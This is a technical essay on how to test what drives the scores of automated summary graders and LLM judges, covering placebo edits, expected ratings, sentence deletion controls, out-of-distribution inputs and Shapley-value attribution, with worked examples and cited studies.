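*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that typos push some judges toward particular verdicts and only make other judges' verdicts more random. Given a loaded question, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina, the judges decided whether a passage supported one person, the other, or neither as the answer. The researchers added typos and informal spellings to 3,822 passages written by a language model, removed punctuation, and compared each judge's verdicts with its verdicts on the clean text.

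At a noise level the researchers considered realistic, between 0.7% and 12.3% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the type of noise. Removing punctuation and capitals had the least effect, and combining typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation had the most. The three judges they ran locally always output the most likely answer, so random sampling does not explain the changes in those judges' verdicts.

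Llama-3.1-8B, the least stable judge, also had the most one-sided changes. After typos, its verdict changed from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times, and in the other direction twice. Its verdict was "neither" for slightly more than half of the clean passages, so the imbalance isn't explained by having too few verdicts that could change the other way. GPT-5.4's verdict changed 30 times in one direction and 24 in the other, which is consistent with chance.

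The 3,822 passages came from only 42 questions, so a few unusual questions could have produced the pattern. Ryu and colleagues checked this by counting questions instead of passages. For Llama, with all three types of noise combined, switches toward a person outnumbered the reverse on 41 of the 42 questions.

These verdicts are about social bias, so they are weak evidence of whether typos would raise or lower a summary's score. Ryu and colleagues also did not have people check that the noisy passages kept their meaning. But the result shows why a tester should record the direction of placebo changes as well as their size. If extra spaces lower scores by 0.2 on average, a real edit that lowers them by 0.3 has lowered them only about 0.1 more than the placebo did.

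### When a coarse scale hides the effect

A judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will give most lightly edited summaries the same score as the originals. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports on a judge that used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. Two versions of one summary are more alike than two separate responses, so they should tie even more often.

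The expected rating, which G-Eval uses, is a finer measure. If P(r) is the probability that the model assigns to rating r, then

expected rating = Σ r × P(r)

Suppose a judge gives a summary a 20% chance of a 3, a 70% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. The expected rating is 3.9. After an edit, the chances are 35%, 60% and 5%, and the expected rating falls to 3.7. The most likely rating is 4 both times, so the printed score would not change.

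This extra detail helps predict which response people prefer. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the expected rating with the most likely one on pairs of responses that people had ranked. On a nine-point scale, both responses had the same most likely rating in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. In these tied pairs, the expected rating favored the response that people preferred 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing.

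The expected rating cannot be calculated if the model's provider does not reveal token probabilities. It is also less useful when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning usually determines the rating before the model states it. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's ratings for single responses from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Some judges put nearly all the probability on one rating even without reasoning. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) describes this problem in ratings of news summaries, and raises the temperature to 10 in the calculation to bring out the remaining differences.

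Another option is to run the judge many times at a temperature above zero and average the ratings. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, G-Eval did this with 20 GPT-4 samples per text. In the example above, however, single ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.55, so detecting the 0.2 drop in one summary would take about 120 runs of each version.

A wider scale is not always better, because it can also register more noise. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence ratings to "4 or 5" and "1 to 3", the extra disagreement from rewording fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. The judges were no more stable, but many of their changes were between neighboring ratings, such as 4 and 5, that the two-way scale treated as the same.

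### Testing every word and sentence

Deleting each sentence and replacing each word once in a summary of ten sentences and 150 words takes 160 tests. At a 5% threshold, about eight of these tests will look significant by chance even if none of the edits affects the score, and a display that highlights those eight would look like an explanation of the score.

iScore makes this worse by showing only the largest change among a word's synonyms. The largest of ten draws of noise averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, compared with 0.56 for the larger of two. A word with ten synonyms can therefore seem almost three times as influential as a word with two when neither matters. Averaging over the synonyms or choosing one before scoring removes this advantage. A tester who wants to keep the maximum can compare it with the largest change from an equal number of placebos.

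Several standard corrections deal with the number of tests:

- **Holm's method** limits the chance of even one false positive. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/160, the next with 0.05/159 and so on, stopping at the first that fails.
- **The Benjamini–Hochberg method** limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. For a limit of 10%, the tester finds the last p-value in the sorted list that is no larger than its position divided by 160, times 0.10, and accepts it and all the smaller ones. This is more lenient and suits a search for leads.
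- **A permutation test** builds its threshold from the data. Sunkavalli randomly reversed the signs of score differences, noted the largest average change across all the comparisons, and repeated this many times. A real change had to exceed 99% of these maxima.

Correcting for multiple tests is demanding when all the tests concern one summary. The smallest p-value must be below about 0.0003, and the placebo ranking described earlier would need 3,199 placebos to produce a value that low. It is more practical to test a few questions across many summaries, such as whether deleting the first sentence lowers scores more than a placebo does. Researchers can use results for individual words to choose questions to test on new summaries.

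Edits to the same summary are related, and so are summaries of the same source, so 500 pooled deletions from 50 documents may contain little more information than 50 independent results. Resampling by document accounts for this. The tester draws 50 documents at random, allowing repeats, keeps every edit from each, and calculates the average change. The tester repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms a confidence interval. Bellibatlu and colleagues' 250 summaries came from only 92 documents, but resampling by document hardly widened their interval for coherence.

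Invariance tests need a different calculation, since a nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was too small. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) uses two one-sided tests. The tester decides how large a change would be negligible, say 0.1 points, then tests whether the average change is above −0.1 and whether it is below +0.1. The results support the claim that the scorer is insensitive to the edit only if both tests pass.

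### A procedure for one scorer and one set of summaries

1. Choose one or two kinds of edit. Write down which way each should move the score and the smallest change, d, that would matter.
2. Fix the scorer's version, prompt and settings. Score about 20 unedited summaries ten times each and calculate s, the typical standard deviation of the repeated scores. If s is zero, one run per text is enough from here on.
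3. Choose enough summaries and runs that the number of summaries times the runs per version is at least 16s²/d². Use more summaries if possible, because the real effect will also vary from text to text.
4. For each real edit, make at least one placebo edit to the same summary. Score the original, the edited version and the placebo in random order. Use expected ratings if the scorer gives whole numbers and its probabilities are available.
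5. For each summary, subtract the placebo's score change from the real edit's score change. Average the results and calculate a confidence interval by resampling source documents.
6. Correct for the number of kinds of edit tested. Use an equivalence test for any edit that should have left the score alone.
7. Check any surprising word or sentence on summaries that played no part in finding it.

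## What else changes when a sentence is removed

A comparison with placebo edits can show that deleting a sentence really lowers a summary's score, but not that the lost content is the reason, because the deletion also shortens the summary, changes its order and may leave the next sentence hard to follow. The result also depends on how the tester removes the sentence.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that explain a model's output by removing part of the input. They differ in how they remove the part, which output they measure, and how they summarize the results. A test of a summary scorer usually measures the score and reports the change from removing each sentence in turn, so the remaining choice is how to remove the sentence.

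### Four ways to take a sentence out

| Method | What the scorer receives | Question the score change answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence and close the gap | A shorter summary, possibly with a rough join | What would this summary score if the writer had left the sentence out and changed nothing else? |
| Mask it | The other sentences in their original places, with placeholders in the gap | How much does the score depend on the words in this position? |
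| Replace it with neutral text | A summary of about the same length, with a sentence that adds little | How much more does this sentence earn than filler? |
| Have a model rewrite the remainder | A smooth summary, partly in new words | What would a well-written summary without this content score? |

Covert and colleagues require that the output no longer depend on a part once the tester has removed it. Blurring part of a photograph fails this requirement because large shapes such as mountains stay visible. Masking a sentence can also fail it, because using one placeholder per word still reveals the sentence's length. A model that rewrites the remaining text may carry some of the deleted content into another sentence. The tester can prevent this by giving the model only the remaining sentences, but the model may then lack the information to resolve a pronoun.

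Masking suits BERT-type scorers better than LLM judges. BERT-type models are trained partly by guessing words hidden behind a mask token, so their training has included the token, although it does not normally appear in the graded summaries used for fine-tuning. Coscia and colleagues masked sentences this way. With an LLM judge, the tester usually has to write a note such as "sentence removed", and the judge may count the note as a flaw in the summary or overlook the gap because of it.

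Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared several removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa models that classify short texts. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or left them in place but blocked the model's attention to them. Deleting the tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention did.

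These results may not apply to deleting whole sentences. Deleting half the words of a text at random leaves gibberish, but deleting one sentence leaves the others intact, so the result may look like something a student would write.

Text that replaces a removed sentence is rarely neutral. A good scorer might take off marks for a sentence like "The article gives further details" because it adds nothing. A tester could instead have a language model write 20 sentences that fit the gap, score the summary with each, and average the results. Covert and colleagues favor this kind of averaging on theoretical grounds, but in Hase and colleagues' comparison it was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. In a summary, some of the new sentences might restore the missing content, and others might say something false.

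Rewriting causes unintended changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews to change whether they started with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They had first added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected these too. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 and stayed there when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the opening vowel, so the vowel did not cause the rise. When Reber and colleagues compared first rewrites with second rewrites, instead of with the originals, the average effect of the opening vowel was close to zero.

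The same correction could work for summaries. The tester has a model remove the sentence and smooth the text, then has it put the sentence back, and compares the two results. The unwanted changes cancel out only if the model makes similar ones in both steps and their effect on the score does not depend on whether the sentence is there. It is doubtful that the changes would be similar, because removing a sentence often requires repairing the text around it and restoring one may not.

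### Five side effects of one deletion

Here is an invented summary of a local news story:

> The town opened a free repair workshop in an old fire station last year. However, it may close in June because the roof leaks. Volunteers in green aprons serve tea to visitors who are waiting for their lamps. The council has offered a room in the sports hall.

Deleting the first sentence removes the facts about what the workshop is, who opened it, where and when. It also has at least five side effects.

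| Side effect | In this summary | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The text gets shorter | 48 words become 34 | Delete the sentence about aprons, which also has 14 words |
| Later sentences move forward | The sentence about the roof moves from second place to first | Move the first sentence to the end instead of deleting it |
| A pronoun loses its referent | Nothing explains what "it" is | Change "it" to "the workshop" before the test |
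| A connective hangs loose | "However" contrasts with nothing | Remove "However" before the test |
| The opening changes | The summary opens with a leaking roof | Put the sentence about aprons first and delete nothing |

If a pronoun or connective depends on the deleted sentence, the tester should repair it in both versions of the summary, so that the versions differ only by that sentence. If the tester repairs only the shortened version, to say "The workshop may close in June", the edit has removed one sentence and improved another.

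Suppose an imaginary scorer gives the original summary 7.0, and 4.8 without its first sentence. It gives the repaired summary 6.9, and 5.5 without its first sentence, so the repair reduces the drop from 2.2 to 1.4. Moving the first sentence to the end of the repaired summary lowers its score by 0.6, and deleting the sentence about aprons lowers it by 0.2. If these effects add up, subtracting 0.6 and 0.2 from 1.4 leaves about 0.6 of the original 2.2-point drop that could be due to the lost content.

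That figure is only a rough guide. The phrase "the workshop" restores a little of the missing information, so the repair undoes some of the content effect as well as the damage. Moving a topic sentence to the end changes both the opening and the order, and makes the ending odd. Removing the sentence about aprons also removes some content, and a scorer that rewards concision might raise the score. Effects can also interact, for example if a scorer penalizes a weak opening more heavily in a short text.

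If the deleted sentence comes from the middle of a summary and nothing later refers to it, a deletion of equal length may be the only control needed. Removing the first sentence calls for more controls, because it can cause all five side effects at once. iScore's tests of the iTELL scorers had no such controls, which is one reason the large drop in score after removing the first sentence is hard to interpret.

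### When the scorer has never seen such a text

Even with these controls, the edited text as a whole may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the scorer's training data. A scorer trained only on complete summaries has had no chance to learn how to score one with a missing sentence. It will still return a score, which may reflect the loss of the sentence or be close to arbitrary.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this problem in image classifiers. Their model correctly classified 76.68% of the test photographs in a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so much of the information was still there, but the original model could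 not use it in that form.

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a procedure called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The researcher removes the supposedly important parts from both the training and the test data, trains a new model, and measures how far accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried any information, removing the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the useless inputs seem important. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they began to remove the informative inputs.

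A developer could apply this to a summary scorer by deleting the first sentence of every training summary, keeping the human grades, and training a new scorer. If the new scorer agreed with the grades almost as well as the old one, the remaining sentences would contain nearly all the information needed to predict the grades. This could happen even if the old scorer relied heavily on first sentences, because students who write good first sentences tend to write good later ones. Morris and colleagues ran a similar test when they trained a RoBERTa model without the source texts.

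Hase and colleagues object to out-of-distribution inputs for a different reason. They argue that the cause of a drop is clear for a single trained model, because the tester changed the input and that changed the output. But people expect the result to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on unfamiliar text the output depends partly on chance factors such as the random numbers used to set the model's starting weights.

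In one example, a model learns to rate the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, which the model never learned to rate. The measured importance of every word therefore depends on a more or less arbitrary baseline. Developers of a fine-tuned scorer can check for this problem by training it several times from different random starts. If the copies agree on complete summaries but disagree on how much a deletion changes the score, that change is weak evidence of what the scorer learned.

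As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added damaged texts to training, pairing each training text with a copy that had the same label but had lost 50% to 95% of its tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The measured importance of words changed too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the words that a random search had picked as important lowered the ordinary models' confidence by an average of 55.8 points. The same procedure lowered the confidence of the models trained on damaged texts by 31.6 points.

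For this remedy to work for summary scorers, people would have to grade the damaged summaries again. Keeping the original label makes sense for a classifier, because a film review with missing words is still positive or negative. But a summary that has lost most of its content no longer deserves its old grade, and a scorer trained to give it that grade would learn to ignore omissions.

### The case for testing the scorer as it is

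Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained model is a different model, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were still very likely informative to the original. *GANMEX* (2020) objects more strongly, describing the procedure as a test of which features matter in the dataset more than a test of a particular model. This objection matters when a student wants to know why a particular scorer gave a low grade.

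Damaged summaries also reach scorers in ordinary use. Students forget to introduce their topic, paste in only part of their text, or begin with "However, it" because they are thinking of the article they just read. If such damage changes a score sharply, the scorer's developers need to know, whether or not the missing content caused the change.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a more theoretical defense of unnatural inputs. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output and argue that we should measure each input's effect by changing only that input, even if the resulting combination never occurs naturally. In their example, a program returns the first of two binary inputs that are always equal in the data. A method that uses only natural combinations gives the two inputs equal credit, although the program ignores the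 second. Changing the inputs separately correctly gives the second no credit.

Suppose a scorer only counts words, and every long summary in the training data covers the main idea while no short one does. A tester who uses only summaries like these can't tell whether the scorer rewards length or coverage of the main idea. To find out, the tester needs a long summary that omits the main idea or a short one that includes it, and neither resembles the training data.

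*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) replies that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs affects the explanation, even though it may have nothing to do with how the model treats ordinary ones. A developer could therefore make the model's treatment of ordinary inputs look better than it is by changing how the model behaves on unfamiliar ones. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) takes a middle position, changing the inputs directly but using only combinations close to the real data.

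For summaries, the middle position is to prefer edits that a student could plausibly have produced. A short summary that covers the main idea is unusual but readable, and a tester can write one without leaving pronouns that refer to nothing or rows of placeholders. Such edits are better for testing whether a scorer rewards coverage. To find out how a deployed scorer will treat a summary whose opening is missing, the tester should delete the opening and leave the remaining text unrepaired.

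### PreSumm: large deletions with small effects

A study of a related model shows that deletions are hard to interpret. In *PreSumm*, Koniaev, Ernst and Cheung (2025) trained a Longformer model to predict how well a document will be summarized. The model receives only the source document, not a summary, and estimates the average score that human graders would give to summaries from several AI systems. The graders scored each summary by the share of a reference summary's facts that it contained. Like the iTELL scorers, the model calculates its output from a classification token.

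The researchers edited 500 test documents, mostly news articles, and recorded the average prediction. They counted a sentence as salient if it had a high ROUGE score against the reference summary.

| Edit to the document | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.528 |
| Remove the 10 most salient sentences | 0.428 |
| Move the same 10 sentences to the end | 0.502 |
| Shuffle all the sentences | 0.486 |
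| Remove the first sentence | 0.506 |
| Delete 30% of the sentences at random | 0.530 |
| Delete 30% of the words at random | 0.470 |
| Keep only the first 3 sentences | 0.553 |

Moving the salient sentences lowered predictions about a quarter as much as removing them did, so their position seems to explain only a small part of the effect. Length alone is unlikely to explain the rest, because predictions hardly changed when the researchers deleted 30% of the sentences at random, and rose when they kept only the first three.

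Short chat conversations could account for part of the gap between moving sentences and removing them. A fifth of the test documents are chats, some only a few lines long. Removing ten sentences from a chat that short leaves nothing, while moving them changes little. Separate results for news articles would show how much of the gap is due to the chats.

Koniaev and colleagues were surprised that deleting 30% of the sentences changed the prediction so little. They suggest that such artificial damage is too far from the training data for the model to judge its effect. This may be right, but deleting 30% of the words produces a much less natural text, and that lowered the prediction by 0.058. A simpler explanation is that most randomly chosen sentences are not salient, and a news article without them still reads much like a news article. Large rises and falls in individual documents could also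 cancel out in the average.

What the model should have predicted is also unclear. A document without its key sentences might be harder to summarize, or easier because there is less to cover. The correct prediction also depends on whether graders would compare the new summaries with the old reference summary, which includes facts no longer in the document. Nobody ran the summarization systems on the edited documents and graded the results, so the accuracy of the lower prediction is unknown. The fall to 0.428 shows only that the model relies on something about the salient sentences.

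## Sentences that repeat or depend on one another

Deleting a sentence, even with good controls, measures only what that sentence adds to a summary that still contains all the others. Deleting each sentence in turn, a procedure called leave-one-out, therefore gives misleading results when two sentences state the same fact or when one makes no sense without another.

Here is an invented summary of a news story:

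> (A) The library will open on Sundays from May. (B) From May, people will be able to visit the library on Sundays. (C) Volunteers will run the front desk.

Suppose a scorer gives 2 points if the main idea appears at least once and 1 point for the detail about volunteers, so the summary scores 3. Deleting either A or B alone doesn't change the score, because the other still states the main idea. Deleting C lowers the score by 1 point. The three effects add up to 1 point, which leaves the other 2 unexplained, and the main idea appears to add nothing to the score. A student who cut both A and B because of these results would lose 2 points.

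In another summary, the sentences depend on each other:

> (D) The museum's new director is Ruth Adeyemi. (E) She wants to abolish entry fees.

The scorer gives 2 points for the fact that Adeyemi wants to abolish entry fees, and none for half of that fact. Deleting either of the two sentences that together state it lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the two effects add up to 4, twice the score of the whole summary.

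Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how repetition distorts such tests in question answering. They gave four language models pages from long documents that stated the fact needed to answer a question in more than one place. They then masked either the passage that annotators had marked as the source or every passage they had found that stated the fact. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was masked but became wrong when all the passages were. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions, all chosen because the needed fact was repeated.

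Yuan and colleagues point out that removing one passage shows whether that passage is necessary, while removing every passage that states the same fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. For the library summary, the tester can reveal the missing 2 points by deleting A and B together and scoring the summary once more.

### The Shapley value

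In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who contributed to it. To use it on a summary, the tester starts with an empty text, adds the sentences one at a time in some order, and notes how much each one raises the score. A sentence's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

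Here n is the number of sentences, and v is the score of a text containing only the sentences in brackets. Pᵢ is the set of sentences that come before sentence i in a given order, and the sum covers all n! orders.

In three of the six possible orders of A, B and C, A comes before B and adds 2 points. In the other three it comes after B and adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 1. B's value is 1 for the same reason. C adds 1 point in every order, so its value is also 1. Whichever of D and E comes second adds 2 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.

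| Sentence | Points lost when deleted | Points when scored alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total (summary scores 3)** | **1** | **5** | **3** |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total (summary scores 2)** | **4** | **0** | **2** |

Scoring each sentence alone makes the opposite mistakes from leave-one-out. It counts the main idea twice and gives no credit for the fact about Adeyemi.

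Shapley values are the only way of dividing a summary's score among its sentences that has all four of the following properties. The values add up to the score of the full summary minus the score of an empty text (efficiency). Two sentences that add the same amount to every combination of the other sentences get the same value (symmetry). A sentence that never changes the score gets zero (null player). If the score is the sum of two others, such as content and wording, each sentence's value is the sum of its values for those two (additivity).

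Leave-one-out considers only the orders in which a sentence comes last, which make up 1/n of the Shapley average, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) show in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. If sentences neither repeat nor depend on one another, each adds the same amount in every order, and the two methods give the same result, as they do for C. The paper's conclusion that the methods can agree only in a degenerate case is therefore too strong.

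### The cost, and cheaper estimates

For a summary of ten sentences, leave-one-out takes 11 scorings, one for the full text and one for each deletion. Exact Shapley values require scoring every subset of the sentences, which takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, scorings. For 20 sentences, leave-one-out takes 21 scorings and exact Shapley values take 1,048,576.

Sampling reduces the number of scorings by averaging over a random selection of orders. Each order of ten sentences takes nine new scorings, because the empty text and the full summary are the same in every order. Fifty orders therefore take about 450 scorings for ten sentences and 950 for 20.

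The estimates improve slowly with more orders. Sentence A adds 2 points in half of the orders and nothing in the rest, so after 50 orders its estimated value has a standard error of 0.14. Halving that error takes 200 orders. For a ten-sentence text, 200 orders require about 1,800 scorings if the tester does not reuse any, which is more than the exact calculation needs. Sampling is therefore mainly useful for longer texts.

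Another approach is to delete random sets of sentences and fit a linear model that predicts the score based on which sentences remain. Each sentence's coefficient estimates its contribution. When fitted to all the subsets in the two examples, this model gives every sentence a coefficient of 1, the same as its Shapley value. Coefficients and Shapley values can differ when three or more sentences interact. Kernel SHAP, a widely used method, corrects for this by weighting some subsets more than others. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) suggests about ten model calls per part as a rule of thumb, or 100 for ten sentences, and warns that accuracy drops substantially with few samples.

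Far fewer random removals can be enough if only a few parts matter. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to find the source sentences that led a language model to write a particular statement. It estimated each sentence's effect with LASSO, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a source of 98 sentences, of which two were mainly responsible for the response. Across three sets of tasks, including news summarization, 32 removals generally identified influential sentences at least as well as leave-one-out. Using so few removals probably works less well on a short summary, where most sentences should affect the score.

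Testers can also treat similar texts as one part. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) wanted to pay the writers of Amazon reviews according to how much each review improved an AI-written summary. A language model rated the summaries, and calculating exact values for eight reviews required 255 summaries. Random sampling and Kernel SHAP gave poor accuracy for the computation they required. Ye and Yoganarasimhan did better by grouping similar reviews, calculating a value for each group and dividing it equally among the members. In the library summary, this method would treat A and B as one part worth 2 points and correctly give each sentence 1 point. But grouping by similarity doesn't help with D and E, which depend on each other without being alike.

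### What the average hides

A, B, D and E all have a Shapley value of 1, but deleting B leaves the score unchanged, while deleting E lowers it by 2 points. A student who needs to shorten a summary cannot learn from these values which sentence to cut. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* makes the more general point that the effect of any particular change is only one of the many comparisons averaged in a Shapley value.

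Dividing the credit also pushes repeated facts down the ranking. The main idea of the library summary is worth twice as much as the detail about volunteers, yet A, B and C tie. If a third sentence repeated the main idea, each of the three would get 0.67, less than C. Yuan and colleagues saw this effect when they applied ContextCite to their documents. The marked passage had an average rank of 2.7 when the fact appeared once and 13.0 when it had copies, although the copies together got about as much credit as a single passage normally did.

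Repeating one sentence can change the value of another. Suppose the museum summary gains a sentence F that repeats E. F names "the new director" instead of "she", but it still earns points only alongside D. The score stays at 2, but D now comes after at least one of E and F in two thirds of the orders, so its value rises from 1 to 1.33. E and F get 0.33 each. If the tester treats E and F as one part, D's value goes back to 1. D's value therefore depends on how the tester divides the text, even when the scorer and the summary stay the same.

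Deleting sentences in pairs reveals much of the repetition and dependence that the average hides. The tester takes the loss from deleting both sentences and subtracts the losses from deleting each one alone. For A and B the result is 2 − 0 = 2, and for D and E it is 2 − 4 = −2. A positive result suggests that the sentences repeat each other, and a negative one that they depend on each other. Ten sentences have 45 pairs, so the whole test takes 56 scorings, including the full text and the ten single deletions. It can still miss a fact that appears three times, because one copy always remains.

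Larger groups need more specialized methods. *SPEX* (2025) notes that an earlier general method for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 parts. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that SPEX can handle up to 1,000, and that ProxySPEX gives equally faithful results with about a tenth of the model calls.

A different objection is that most subsets are texts nobody would write, so the scorer may be scoring unfamiliar inputs. Only 56 of the 1,024 subsets of ten sentences keep eight or more of them. The Shapley formula also gives half its weight to cases where the sentence is added to a text containing at most four of the other nine. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some combinations should be excluded, and that including them is one reason Shapley values can mislead.

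One response is to average only over orders that make sense. If the tester adds sentences only in their original order, every intermediate text is the beginning of the summary, and the calculation takes only 11 scorings. A then gets 2 points, B gets 0 and C gets 1, which fits the intuition that B is superfluous. But D gets 0 and E gets 2, although E is worth nothing without D. By choosing the orders, the tester decides in advance how to treat sentences that depend on each other.

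### When the judge's scores vary at random

Shapley's guarantees assume that a text always gets the same score. An LLM judge may score the same text differently each time, so *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows which guarantees still hold.

Efficiency fails if the judge rescores a subset each time the calculation uses its score. For example, a higher score for D alone raises D's value and lowers E's. If the judge gives D alone 0.4 points the first time and 0 the second, D's value becomes 1.2 while E's stays at 1, and their total of 2.2 no longer matches the summary's score of 2.

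Symmetry and the null-player property still hold, but only for the scores the tester observes. Two sentences get equal values if their measured contributions are equal in every combination, but random variation makes this unlikely. It also means that a sentence with no real effect will usually get a value slightly above or below zero.

Saving the score of each subset and reusing it restores all three guarantees and reduces the number of calls for ten sentences from 10,240 to 1,024. But the values then add up perfectly even when another run would produce quite different ones. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make a model look less random than it is in use. A reasonable compromise is to score each subset several times and reuse the average, then repeat the whole calculation to see how much the values change.

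Naudot and colleagues also describe a method that needs fewer scorings. It calculates Shapley values within a small window of neighboring parts and leaves the rest of the text in place. With a window of three, ten sentences take at most 64 scorings. This should work for a pronoun that refers to the previous sentence, but not for a conclusion that repeats the opening. The method loses the Shapley properties of efficiency and symmetry even when the judge is perfectly consistent.

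### Shapley rankings and the reasons that LLMs give

Asking an LLM which sentences influenced a score would take much less computation. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) compared such answers with Shapley rankings in *From Scoring to Explanations*. The scorers in their study rate teaching rather than summaries, but they also apply a rubric to a text.

The data came from transcripts of elementary school mathematics lessons, divided into 6,005 segments of 15 minutes. An expert had rated the teacher's feedback to students in each segment from 1 to 7. Bueno and colleagues fine-tuned eight BERT-type models on 4,775 segments and used the other 1,230 to test these models and nine prompted LLMs. They used SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, to rank sentences for the fine-tuned models, and asked each LLM to list the ten sentences that had most influenced the score.

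They then deleted the ten sentences one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and scored the transcript after each deletion. For six of the models, they also deleted random sentences of similar length. The table shows the total fall in score after ten deletions, calculated from the average change per deletion. A negative number means the score rose.

| Model | Source of the ranking | Top-ranked sentences deleted | Random sentences deleted | Standard deviation of the model's scores |
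|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.329 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.219 | 0.075 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.049 | −0.064 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | The LLM itself | 0.388 | −0.036 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The LLM itself | 0.174 | −0.076 | 1.60 |
| Mistral Small | The LLM itself | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.77 |

All six models gave lower scores when the top-ranked sentences were removed than when random ones were. But removing the top-ranked sentences did not always change the score more. DeBERTa V3 large's score rose by 0.064 after the random deletions and fell by 0.049 after the ranked ones. Qwen3's score fell by the most points when sentences it had chosen itself were removed. However, the fine-tuned models' scores vary much less from one transcript to another. The fall for BERT large is 80% of the standard deviation of its scores, compared with 34% for Qwen3 and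 4% for Mistral Small.

The order in which sentences are deleted also matters. If the ranking is good, the score should fall most after the first deletion and less after each later one. BERT large's score followed this pattern, but more than a third of Qwen3's total drop came with the tenth deletion, when the score should have fallen least.

On average, only one or two of the ten sentences an LLM picked were also in the SHAP top ten. Deleting the LLMs' choices changed the fine-tuned models' scores much less than deleting the SHAP choices did. Deleting the top SHAP sentence often changed an LLM's score substantially, but deleting further SHAP sentences had little additional effect.

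Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP rankings are more faithful and that LLM reasons are unreliable as explanations of a score. The evidence for SHAP on the fine-tuned models is fairly good, although SHAP has an advantage there because it measures how those same models respond when sentences are missing. The evidence against the LLMs' reasons is weaker. The reported averages let rises and falls in score cancel out, so an LLM that correctly identified good feedback in some lessons and bad feedback in others could appear to have picked unimportant sentences. The study also did not calculate Shapley values for the LLMs, which would have allowed a direct comparison with their stated reasons.

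The scorers were also inaccurate. The fine-tuned models were off by 0.96 to 1.00 points on average, no better than giving every segment the median rating, which is off by 0.96. The LLMs were off by 1.02 to 1.98. A ranking can accurately describe what drives such a score without revealing anything about good teaching. Bueno and colleagues had no human judgments of which sentences should have mattered, so they could test which sentences the scorers relied on but not whether the scorers were right to rely on them.

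### Giving credit to checklist items

Shapley values can also test the standard a judge applies, rather than the text it judges. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied judges that answer a list of yes-or-no checks and pass a text only if every answer is yes. Their calculation removes checks instead of sentences and keeps the text and the answers the same.

In this setting the Shapley value has a simple exact formula. If k checks fail a text, each gets 1/k of the responsibility and the others get none. That share counts as credit if the text is flawed and as blame if it is good. The judge doesn't need to grade anything again, because its saved answers determine the result for any shorter checklist.

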